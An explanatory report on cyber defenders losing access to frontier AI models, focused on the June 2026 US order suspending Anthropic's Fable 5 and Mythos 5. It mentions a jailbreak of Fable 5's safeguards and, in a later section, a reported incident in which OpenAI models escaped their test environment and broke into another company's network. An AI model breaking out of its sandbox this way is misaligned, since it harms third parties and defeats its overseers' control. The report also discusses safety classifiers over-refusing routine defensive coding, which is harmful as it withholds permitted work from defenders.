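# What happens when cyber defenders suddenly lose access to a frontier AI model

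## How defenders use frontier models, and how access can end

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable models at a given time. During 2026, such models became working tools for defenders, the software vendors, open-source maintainers, corporate security teams, incident responders and public agencies that protect computer systems. Defenders use them to find errors in software before attackers do, to write and test fixes, and to work out how an intruder got in.

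The strongest of these models run only on computers that their providers control, so defenders rent access and can lose it. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, avoid this dependence but are generally weaker. A withdrawal is sudden when users get too little notice to finish their work or hand it over. The main case so far began on 12 June 2026, when Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, switched off its two newest models for all customers to comply with a US government order. General access returned on 1 July. The harm from such a gap depends largely on what work was unfinished when it began.

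### From a flaw to an installed fix

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a software error that an attacker could use. Remediation is the process of getting from a confirmed flaw to a fix running on users' machines. A flaw in Firefox, Mozilla's web browser, illustrates the early steps.

Claude found this flaw in the browser's JavaScript engine, the component that runs the programs inside web pages. Frontier models have changed discovery more than any other step. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic introduced in April 2026, does this work. A user gives the model a program and a brief instruction. The model looks for likely weak spots in the code, tests each one, and reports what it finds with a working exploit, meaning code or input that takes advantage of the flaw. This work used to take a skilled researcher weeks.

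A finding then needs confirmation, because a crash may not affect security and the model may be wrong. An Anthropic researcher reproduced the Firefox flaw on a separate virtual machine running the latest Firefox release, and two colleagues then confirmed it. By the time they had checked and submitted that report, Claude had produced fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla eventually encouraged Anthropic to send its findings in bulk without checking each one.

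The reporting team filed the private report in Bugzilla, Mozilla's issue tracker, with a description of the flaw and a proposed patch that Claude had written and the team had validated. For open-source software more widely, Anthropic (2026) relies on outside security firms to sort and confirm Claude's findings and report them to maintainers. By 2 November, it had disclosed 5,087 flaws this way and knew of patches for 629.

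Many organisations with access to Mythos Preview also use it to write patches, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, suggests a fix for each finding and rates its severity and confidence, but a person must review and approve every patch. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the scan can run on Mythos 5, while the session that implements the fix uses whatever models the customer already has in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Customers who lose access to the scanning model may therefore still be able to implement fixes.

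The next step is testing the patch, which has to close the hole in every supported version of the software without breaking anything else. A model can write and run many of these tests, and some organisations use Mythos Preview to check for new flaws before a release. Engineers who know the code still judge whether a change is safe to ship. The vendor then releases the update on its own schedule, usually with a public advisory. Installing it is up to whoever runs the software, such as a hospital's IT department or a phone's owner, and the model is least involved in this step. Mosk, who measured how quickly vendors issue fixes, cautions that the release of a fix does not show whether or when users installed it.

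In June 2026, Anthropic believed that verifying, disclosing and patching flaws had become the bottleneck. If so, much of the damage from a sudden loss of access comes after a flaw has been found but before it is patched. Losing access doesn't make an undiscovered flaw any less hidden, though an attacker may still find it. A confirmed and reported flaw is more exposed, because it has been described in writing, several people know about it, and there is usually a date on which the details become public.

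### Coordinated disclosure and its deadlines

That date comes from coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw tells the software maker privately, allows time for a fix, and then publishes the details. The disclosure deadline is the date when the finder may publish even if no fix exists. The usual allowance is 90 days, according to Tech Brew. Anthropic now aims for 30 days for flaws of critical or high severity and 45 days for the rest, and may also publish once a patch is out. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, has quoted a 90-day target from what appears to be an earlier version of Anthropic's policy.

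A deadline gives the maker a reason to act on a report promptly and lets users learn of the risk, but attackers learn of it too. Mosk cites work by Bilge and Dumitras (2012) showing that attacks on a flaw can rise by several orders of magnitude after publication. Losing the model it was using to write the fix does not by itself extend the maker's deadline. If the model disappears on day 20 of a 30-day period, the maker has ten days to finish by other means or ask for more time. Anthropic can grant an extension because its policy allows exceptions for compelling security reasons and commits the company to pacing its reports to what maintainers can absorb.

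Most publicly disclosed flaws have a CVE identifier, a number in the international catalogue Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. Each record lists the affected vendor, publication date, severity and type of weakness, and usually names the finder. The catalogue contains little or nothing about flaws still being fixed privately, so a team that loses its notes on such a flaw can't rebuild them from it.

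A zero-day is a software flaw that attackers use before the vendor has issued a fix, so defenders start out behind. Mosk cites an estimate by Jibunoh and colleagues (2026) that zero-days stay unpatched for a median of 9 days and a mean of 34 after an attack is detected. A mean that far above the median implies that some fixes take months, and a two- or three-week interruption in model access could begin and end before one of those fixes is ready.

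### Project Glasswing and the models behind it

Attackers can also use models that find software flaws, so providers have been selective about who gets access. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives vetted organisations its strongest cyber-capable models for defensive work. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists twelve launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and Anthropic itself, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

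The programme began with Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that Anthropic did not put on general sale. Mosk notes that Anthropic had not trained it to find flaws, and that the ability emerged from better reasoning about code and greater autonomy. Its early finds included a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that let an attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to it. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times. Anthropic reported "thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities", but it used the term for flaws that developers did not yet know about, so the count does not measure how many were under attack.

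On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two successors, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was released to everyone with safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that flag requests as dangerous and block the main model from answering them. A weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. A model that takes over in this way, or that a team switches to when its first choice is unavailable, is called a fallback model. Anthropic said that fewer than 5% of sessions involved any such fallback, though a security team would presumably encounter it far more often than the average user. Mythos 5 went only to Glasswing partners, with the cyber safeguards lifted.

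Access has since widened. In August Anthropic opened Mythos 5 to business customers through Claude Security and began working with security companies to build it into their products. A utility or hospital can now depend on Mythos through another company's product, without having an Anthropic account. In October Anthropic set up three tiers of access for vetted security professionals (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026), and Glasswing members are moving into the most restricted one. OpenAI was already vetting defenders under a similar two-tier system in June, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

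As of December 2026, the current Claude models are Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that Fable and Mythos still share one underlying model. The table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* compares them with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, and includes a cybersecurity score for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber.

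### Six ways to lose a model

| How access ends | Who decides | Usual notice | Can the loss be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled retirement | The provider | Weeks to months | Rarely; users move to a successor |
| Outage | Nobody; a technical failure | None | Yes, usually within hours |
| Account suspension | The provider, for one customer | Often none | Sometimes, on appeal or once the customer corrects the fault |
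| Safety recall | The provider | Little or none | Yes, if the provider finds an adequate safeguard |
| Government order | A government, with the provider carrying it out | Can be none | Yes, if the government lifts the order |
| New safeguards that refuse work they used to allow | The provider, sometimes under government pressure | Often none for a particular task | In part, through vetting or later adjustment |

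Retirement is the least disruptive of these for a team that reads the retirement notices, because the team can finish open repairs on the old model and try the new one before switching. An outage leaves no time to prepare, but the same model normally returns.

A single customer can lose access while others keep it, sometimes for a trivial reason. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company may narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies. An organisation using Anthropic's developer platform can also lose access by accident. The middle tier allows 75 users and the top tier 25, including administrators, and an organisation that exceeds its limit loses the programme's access in all its workspaces until it removes the extra users. From 15 December 2026, the lowest tier, Defense Access, will stop accepting API keys, the passwords that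 programs use to reach a model, so automated scanners that still rely on them will stop working under the programme. An organisation can remove extra users in minutes, but getting approved takes longer. Anthropic aims to review applications in two days for Defense Access and two weeks for the middle tier, where demand is currently causing delays.

A provider might recall a model because someone has found a serious jailbreak, a technique for getting past its safeguards. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to begin deploying mitigations immediately after confirming a jailbreak of the most severe kind, such as one that attackers were using to devastate power grids or banks. It did not specify whether a mitigation could mean switching the model off. A recall in such a case would take the model away from defenders during the attack they most needed help with.

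A government order can be just as abrupt. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the June order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on the day the company disabled both models. The provider can't promise a return date in such a case, because the government decides when access can resume.

A partial loss of access is easier to overlook because the model is still available. When Fable 5 returned in July, it had a new classifier that, by Anthropic's account, flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Some of this is deliberate, because Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. When a classifier blocks a request in Anthropic's applications, the user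 sees a notice and gets an answer from the fallback model. Customers who connect their own software have to configure the fallback themselves, and a repair pipeline without one may stall.

A partial loss of access can also become less severe. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1 in early tests. Both versions are later than the one available in early June, so the tests don't show whether Fable now permits everything it did then.

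### What a team loses

The most obvious loss is the model itself, and how much that matters depends on the task and on how much better the model is than the next best one the team can use. In a test that Pogorelec describes, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published flaws, and Opus 5.5 found 81.3% with its safeguards disabled. Most teams would have to use Opus with its safeguards on, so the gap in finding flaws is probably larger in practice. The gap may be smaller for repairs, since Anthropic tells customers that its generally available models can review code, patch known issues and sort security alerts without special approval.

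Defenders who lose access to a model can also lose work in progress. A long investigation builds up a record of which explanations the model has ruled out, how to reproduce the flaw, why an earlier patch failed and what remains to test. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 as able to run engineering work for days and coordinate hundreds of subordinate agents, so this record can be large, and little of it may exist outside the provider's tools. Claude Security also tracks whether a customer has fixed each finding, which makes it a convenient main list of open repairs, but it is risky to have no other copy. Anthropic keeps traffic to its Mythos-class models for 30 days, but this is for safety monitoring and is not a backup for customers.

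How much a team loses depends heavily on how access ends. If a provider withdraws one model but leaves accounts open, the team may still be able to read its old sessions and continue them on a weaker model. If the provider suspends the team's account, the team may lose those sessions as well as the model. In either case, a team loses much less if it keeps its reproduction steps, test results and draft patches in its own issue tracker.

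The loss of skill is the slowest to develop. A team that has relied on a model to find and patch vulnerabilities for a year may have fewer people who can do the work by hand, because experienced staff are out of practice or newer staff never learned. This would hardly matter in a two-hour outage, but it would in one lasting several weeks, particularly if the fallback model makes more mistakes that someone has to catch.

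A vendor that gains access to a frontier model can also lose help from outside researchers. Many vendors pay independent researchers for flaws they report, and Mosk looked at what those researchers did after Glasswing began. Researchers who had worked only on the code of firms with access to Mythos Preview reported 57% fewer flaws in it, and about two and a half times as many in other vendors' code. They had moved to software the model hadn't reached. Mosk did not study what happens when access ends, and the researchers might well return if the loss lasted long enough for flaws to become easier to find again. In the first weeks, though, a vendor that lost the model would have fewer outsiders looking at its code than it had before the model arrived.

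## The June 2026 withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 only three days after releasing them. Few teams could have come to depend on either model in that time, so a sudden loss could probably do more harm than the June withdrawal did. The withdrawal is better evidence of how fast access can end and how unevenly it can come back.

### Release and shutdown

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Mythos 5 went to organisations that already had Claude Mythos Preview, including the members of Project Glasswing. Everyone else got Fable 5, which had safeguards. Less than three months earlier, Anthropic had judged that no existing safeguards were good enough to release such a model publicly.

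The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. Using export-control powers, the department ordered the company to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Americans could in principle have kept their access, but the order took effect at once and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everybody. A US official confirmed that the letter came from Commerce, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

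Accounts differ slightly on when the models were shut down. The U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from five senators who later questioned the administration, puts the worldwide shutdown within hours of the order. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) puts it a day later. Both may be right, since the order arrived when it was already 10:21 p.m. in London, where Chatham House is based.

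Customers had no warning. A team running a long job on Fable 5 that evening could not have finished it there, but it could have resumed the work on Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic kept available.

### Mythos Preview stayed on

Glasswing's members had worked on Mythos Preview since April, and early coverage made it hard to tell whether that model had been withdrawn too. Bloomberg announced the end of "Mythos access" in its headline without naming a version. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* described both Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview as available to vetted partners "before Friday", so readers could easily conclude that both had been withdrawn.

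At least some users kept access to Preview. In its 12 June statement, Anthropic named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and said that access to all its other models would continue. Several companies then told Bloomberg that they could still use Preview, according to heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*. Two of them, the security firm Dragos and the network-equipment maker Cisco, confirmed this officially. Anthropic declined to comment. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, which covers the same Bloomberg report, says only that "some" early testers kept Preview, so others may have lost it. The only organisation that heise online names as having lost access is ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, which almost certainly had none in the first place.

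The confusion about ENISA began before the order. Techzine, relying on Bloomberg's sources, reported that the agency was joining Glasswing, but The Next Web quoted an ENISA spokesperson as saying that access had "been offered but the conditions are still being agreed". An ENISA official also confirmed that the agency had no active access, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*, and the EU still had to set up a secure way of using the model. Negotiations over the nature and scope of that access then continued for months. In June, the agency lost the prospect of getting Mythos soon.

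For established Glasswing partners, the withdrawal seems to have removed a three-day-old upgrade and left them with Preview, an older but strong tool. By 2 June, about 50 initial partners had used Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, by Anthropic's count. The effect on the roughly 150 organisations that Anthropic added on 2 June is less clear. Each had to meet Anthropic's conditions before starting, and some were probably still waiting ten days later. The order may have delayed them, though none appears to have said so publicly.

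### The government's reasons

Anthropic said that the Commerce letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had supplied evidence only verbally. The administration said publicly that it feared hostile actors could bypass the safeguards and misuse the models, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic cleared to release Mythos AI to 100 US firms* (2026), a repost of an Australian news story, identifies those actors as military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries of concern. Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government had learned of their report. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reports that worry about Chinese access to Mythos, together with a call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy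 Jassy, alarmed the administration.

Anthropic's own statements support a stronger case for the order. The company describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards, and Anthropic had said at launch that someone would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities at once. An official who believed this and heard within days of the launch that someone had got past the safeguards had some reason to stop access first and investigate afterwards, because the government can lift an order but can't undo an attack on a power grid.

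Anthropic replied that the finding was too minor to justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people. It said that weaker models already on sale could do the same things, and that applying that standard to the whole industry would essentially stop new releases. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a statutory process with clear rules and a technical basis.

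Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in this view, but some outsiders who knew the details shared it. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards on vulnerability disclosure, saw a copy of Amazon's findings and judged that they concerned defensive work, not mass exploitation. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both Fable 5's original safeguards and the later ones, and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That opinion complicates the government's case, though strong safeguards might still fall short of what national security officials wanted.

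Some observers doubted that foreign access was the real concern. Peter Swire, a Georgia Tech professor and former adviser to the Clinton and Obama administrations, told Scientific American, in *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model*, that officials had imposed export controls to stop everyone, including Americans, from using the models. Bove gives this some support, citing a Politico report that the administration had asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily. The terms of the first partial return suggest that foreign access was the concern, because officials readmitted American organisations and kept foreign ones out. But ordinary American users of Fable 5 also remained without access, so the terms don't settle the question.

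Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad. Earlier in the year the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the company refused to let it use the models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. But on 26 June OpenAI also limited public access to its newest model, GPT-5.6, after discussions with the administration, which suggests that the June order reflected a wider worry among officials about what such models could do, and not only the quarrel with Anthropic.

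### The security leaders' letter

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross to lift the order. Reports of its size differ because people kept signing it. Axios counted more than 40 signatures on the evening of Sunday 14 June. On Monday, Defense One's *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model* (2026) reported 30-plus, probably from an earlier copy, while The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* reported roughly 100. SC Media counted 126 on or before 16 June, when Axios reported nearly 150.

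The 126 signatories included at least 26 current or former heads of security and 21 chief executives. Joe Levy, who runs the security company Sophos; Sandra McLeod, Zoom's security chief; and Abhishek Arya of Google, who founded OSS-Fuzz, a service that automatically tests open-source software for flaws, all signed. Many signatories work for companies that sell security products or build on AI models, so they had a stake in the outcome, but they were also well placed to know what their teams used.

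They argued that the order had taken the best models away from defenders without any real risk to justify it. In their view, Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best American ones, and the Chinese government probably had better unpublished models. They also wrote that Mythos-class models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that several other models could do what had worried officials. They asked for democratically made rules based on scientific evidence, and for restrictions no wider than public safety required.

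The claim that defenders had lost their best models is hard to reconcile with the claim that other models could do the same things. Zack Korman, cofounder of the AI security startup Embroidery, said the letter's statements contradicted each other, and noted that most defenders couldn't get Mythos anyway because Glasswing was so exclusive. Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran who himself opposed the order, accused some signatories of playing down abilities they had earlier presented as a threat.

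The signatories' position can be consistent, but only in a way that weakens their argument. The ability in Amazon's report may have been commonplace while Fable 5 was still the best publicly available model for long and difficult coding work. If so, the order prevented little misuse, but it also took less from security teams than the letter implies. Stamos himself told Axios that nobody could hand Fable 5 the entire Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and ask for all its security bugs. Fable 5's safeguards already sent such requests to Opus 4.8, which remained available after the order.

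### The return in stages

Approved American organisations were the first to regain access to Mythos 5, two weeks after the order, while Fable 5 remained unavailable. In a letter of 26 June, Lutnick told Anthropic's chief compute officer that joint work on the risks had "yielded significant progress" and that the company could release the model to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026) reported that Reuters had also seen the letter. The approved partners were more than 100 companies and federal agencies, all American.

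Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July through its applications and developer platform. It gave no firm date for restoring access through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services, but promised to do so as quickly as possible. Subscribers on most paid plans could use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July, after which they had to pay for it with usage credits.

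*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), which draws on three news agencies, places the end of the restrictions at the end of June. Fable 5 was therefore unavailable for about nineteen days, roughly six times as long as it had been available. Some aggregator sites say the models returned on 18 June, but that can't be right, because Commerce would have had no reason to permit a limited release on 26 June if they had already been back for a week.

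Mythos 5 partners outside the United States waited longer for access to return, and it seems not to have returned on a single date. On 30 June Anthropic was still coordinating with the government about the remaining domestic and international partners. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, in its notice about the lifting of the controls, mentions restored access only for "a set of US organizations". Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations after the controls ended.

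The earliest publicly dated access abroad was ENISA's, which a European Commission spokesperson confirmed on 10 September, 90 days after the order (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*). The order caused at most part of that delay, because ENISA and Anthropic had not agreed terms before it and were still negotiating after the controls ended. ENISA had also already received another strong model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber.

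By the time ENISA began testing Mythos 5, Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get. The technology site tbreak reported in early September that this version was also available only to a set of American organisations while Anthropic worked with the government to widen access. Nationality therefore still affected who got the newest model, even after the government had formally withdrawn its order.

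| Group | What it lost on 12 June | When access returned |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 users worldwide | Fable 5, but not older Claude models | 1 July on Anthropic's own services; no firm date on other companies' clouds |
| Approved US companies and agencies | Mythos 5; some are known to have kept Mythos Preview | From 26 June |
| Glasswing partners outside the US | Mythos 5; Anthropic said other models were unaffected | No general date known; still waiting after 30 June |
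| ENISA | An offer of access whose terms were not settled | The Commission confirmed access to Mythos 5 on 10 September |

The table omits foreign staff of American companies because their position after 26 June is unclear. The original order covered them wherever they worked. In August the senators asked how the administration would avoid cutting off allied users, operators of critical infrastructure, and foreign employees who posed no security risk. They requested an answer within 30 days.

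### What Anthropic changed to get the models back

Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable 5's "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove. The main technical change was the new safety classifier, which Anthropic trained working closely with the government. Anthropic reported that the classifier stopped the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases.

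Anthropic also promised designated government partners early access to future models and their safeguards, so that they could test both before a broad release. It committed to telling officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and to providing staff and computing power for joint research. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners on a common scale for rating jailbreaks. The draft scale rates a technique on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily someone could discover it.

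Amazon's finding would presumably have scored low for added ability on such a scale, given Anthropic's tests of weaker models. A low score might have prevented the June order if officials had accepted the scale and the tests. The proposal doesn't require them to, so customers can't rely on it to prevent another order.

Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier caused more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. The company promised to reduce these errors but did not give a rate, so a security team could not tell in advance what share of its legitimate requests it would lose.

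During the shutdown, Moussouris had predicted that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders. In early July she published Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, in which she pointed out that routine coding and debugging "is the daily work of defense". Organisations with vetted access to Mythos could avoid the problem, but most that need help will never qualify for it. She also expected other American developers to make their safeguards oversensitive for fear that the government would single them out next, while attackers kept using open-weight and foreign models.

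Moussouris was right about the direction of the change, as Anthropic's admission shows, but the size of its effect on security work is less clear. Her one specific example of an absurd refusal involves bee flatulence and a filter against biological weapons, which is a different safeguard. She also runs a company that sells help with vulnerability management, though that hardly disqualifies her, since that work gives her a close view of how security teams repair flaws.

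She compares the order with two earlier controls. In the 1990s, American export rules treated strong encryption as a munition, so browsers and web services shipped with weak encryption that attackers could exploit. The later control was a set of rules on intrusion software under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on arms and dual-use exports. Those rules would have required licences for urgent exchanges of information about flaws and attacks, and she renegotiated them as a member of the US delegation. Both cases support her point that controls on security technology can hurt defenders. They are less useful for judging a classifier that reroutes some requests to a somewhat weaker model, because the user still gets an answer.

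An incident in July comes closer to the harm she describes. During an internal evaluation, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into another company's network. According to the U.S. Senate letter, that company had to rely on a Chinese model for its investigation because refusals by American frontier models hindered forensics and incident response. The senators did not identify the American models, so the case isn't evidence against Fable 5's new classifier in particular. But it shows a defender losing useful help during an attack while the models were still available.

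### The search for work that stopped

First-hand accounts of disruption during the nineteen days are scarce. Only Dragos and Cisco have spoken publicly about their access, and both said they still had Mythos Preview. No named defender appears to have said that the order interrupted a scan, delayed a fix or kept a report from reaching a maintainer. None of the signatories quoted by Axios and SC Media gave such an example, though they had good reason to.

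Scientific American used work at two companies to illustrate what defenders stood to lose. Mozilla had used Mythos Preview to identify 271 vulnerabilities that it fixed in Firefox 150, and earlier work with Opus 4.6 had helped uncover 22 security-sensitive bugs in Firefox 148. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, had tested Mythos on live code, where the model could combine several minor bugs and check whether attackers could exploit them. All of this work predated Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the order did not cover the models Mozilla had used.

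Most of the rest is prediction. Edgard Capdevielle, chief executive of the security company Nozomi Networks, warned of a "massive imbalance", since policy binds defenders but not attackers. Swire worried that weakened banks abroad would endanger American ones, because intruders can enter through a foreign partner and then move across connected systems. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, expected the order to put customers off American suppliers and push them towards Chinese ones. These predictions are plausible if the loss of access is long or repeated. Woodward's could come true even without much immediate disruption, if customers remember the suspension when choosing a supplier. The senators noted that shares in one Chinese AI laboratory roughly doubled after the suspension, but this is weak evidence that customers switched, since investors may only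 have been betting that they would.

No one seems to have traced a breach to the loss of access. In June, CERT-EU, which handles cybersecurity for the EU's institutions, recorded intrusions by unknown attackers into the French state's messaging service Tchap and a World Food Programme registration portal in Gaza. Google also rushed out a fix for a Chrome flaw that attackers were already using. CERT-EU did not link any of these events to the models' withdrawal in its descriptions of them.

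The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that the gap did no harm. To blame a breach on it, an investigator would have to show that attackers used a flaw that defenders would have fixed in time with Fable 5 or Mythos 5 but couldn't with the models they still had. Few victims could show that, even with full access to their own records. Coordinated disclosure also keeps unfinished repairs private, so outsiders couldn't tell a patch delayed by the gap from any other slow patch. Attackers could also exploit a flaw months after defenders failed to find it in June.

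### How far the case generalises

The withdrawal shows that on a Friday evening a provider can lose the right to offer a model and have to shut it off within hours, with no date for its return. But a single case is weak evidence of how often this will happen or how much damage it does on average. No comparable group of defenders kept Fable 5, and nobody appears to have published repair times for the weeks before, during and after the gap.

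The June withdrawal also came early in the models' use. Access to Mythos 5 has widened since August, so an order of the same length now would interrupt teams that have had months to adapt their work to a Mythos model. Some of these teams may not know which model their supplier uses. If the order also covered the older models, the teams would not have the fallback that Glasswing's members had in June.

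The next order might not affect everyone equally, either. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's briefing for clients, advises companies to consider whether they need controls to establish the nationality of AI users. If Anthropic had been able to establish its users' nationality on 12 June, American teams could have kept using the models and only foreign teams would have lost them. Fewer defenders would have lost access, but those who did might have waited longer to get it back, because millions of American users would not have been pressing Anthropic and the government to settle.

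## Models of how an interruption changes the race to fix flaws

Nobody has published repair times from the June gap, so any estimate of the harm from a longer gap has to come from a model of how people find, fix and attack flaws. The formal models discussed here cover the parts of a sudden withdrawal, which can be combined with simple arithmetic, but none simulates the whole event.

### Whether someone else will find the same flaw

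An unfixed flaw does harm only if an attacker learns of it. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), worked out what follows from that. Suppose a researcher is the first person to find a flaw. If she reports it, the vendor releases a fix and the details together, and attackers go after everyone who hasn't installed the fix. Call the cost of those attacks P. If she keeps quiet, there may be no attacks at all. But an attacker may find the flaw independently and exploit it in secret, at a cost S, and P follows anyway once the secret gets out. If r is the chance of such a rediscovery, reporting lowers the expected cost only when

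r(S + P) > P

Rescorla thought S was usually small compared with P, because few attackers know about a secret flaw and using it heavily exposes it. If S is a quarter of P, reporting is worthwhile only when r exceeds 80%.

Rescorla estimated r from the number of flaws. If a program contains many flaws and people find them in random order, the chance that someone rediscovers a particular one is at most the share of flaws that are ever found. He looked for signs that years of searching were depleting the supply, and found very few. The rate of discovery showed no significant decline in any of the four operating-system releases he examined. On the most favourable reading, people would find half of the remaining flaws in about two and a half years (elsewhere in the paper he says three and a half). He concluded that the data could not show that finding and disclosing flaws was worth the effort,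 but allowed that the answer might change if vendors could fix flaws without revealing them.

The model's weak point is its assumption that people find flaws in random order. If they tend to find the same ones, r is much higher, as Rescorla acknowledged. Cramer (2004) objected within the month that Rescorla had set r too low. Another critic cited experience as evidence that discoveries overlap strongly, and Rescorla replied that how often people independently rediscover flaws was an open question that needed more study.

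AI tools have since produced a lot of evidence that different people find the same flaws, at least in heavily searched code. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, wrote in a note reposted by Willison (2026) that reports had risen from two or three a week to between five and ten a day in about two years. He described daily duplicates as "something that never happened before". Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), another kernel developer, said different groups were reporting the same flaw within the few days it takes to merge a fix. According to the kernel's new documentation, quoted by Slashdot (2026), such bugs often surface across several researchers on the same day.

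*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) found a similar pattern in a controlled test of eight AI code reviewers. The best three together caught about nine in ten of the flaws, and all eight together caught only one more flaw than the best four. All eight missed the same 23 flaws, far more than would be expected if their errors were independent.

The kernel duplicates came from people reporting bugs, not exploiting them, and few programs attract as much attention as Linux. Still, an attacker with a similar model would presumably find many of the same flaws, while an older model might find mainly the easier ones. In the code-review test, GPT-6 sol caught 58 flaws that GPT-5.6 sol missed, and missed only four that the older model caught. If that pattern is general, flaws that only the withdrawn model could find are relatively safe for a while, and a team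 should worry first about the flaws on its list that weaker models can also find.

### How long to keep a flaw secret

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a coordinator who decides how long to keep a flaw secret and a vendor who decides when to release a patch. The best disclosure deadline lies between immediate publication and permanent secrecy, because the vendor needs time to write a patch but also a reason to hurry.

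That reasoning treats delay as the vendor's choice. After a sudden withdrawal, the vendor can't avoid part of the delay, and publishing on the original date exposes users without making the vendor any faster. This is a good argument for an extension. But vendors that expect extensions have less reason to keep a fallback model ready, and the coordinator can't easily check how much of a vendor's work depended on the lost model.

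An extension is also worth less if the flaw doesn't stay secret. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) argue that delayed publication protects users only if attackers don't already know the flaw, the vendor patches it before others rediscover it, and users have time to install the patch before attackers reverse-engineer it. They think AI is weakening all three conditions. The evidence is mixed on how quickly attackers exploit a published flaw. Landolt and colleagues cite work showing that the time from patch to exploit has fallen to hours, but *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI vulnerability research, found that the time from disclosure to attack had not shortened noticeably.

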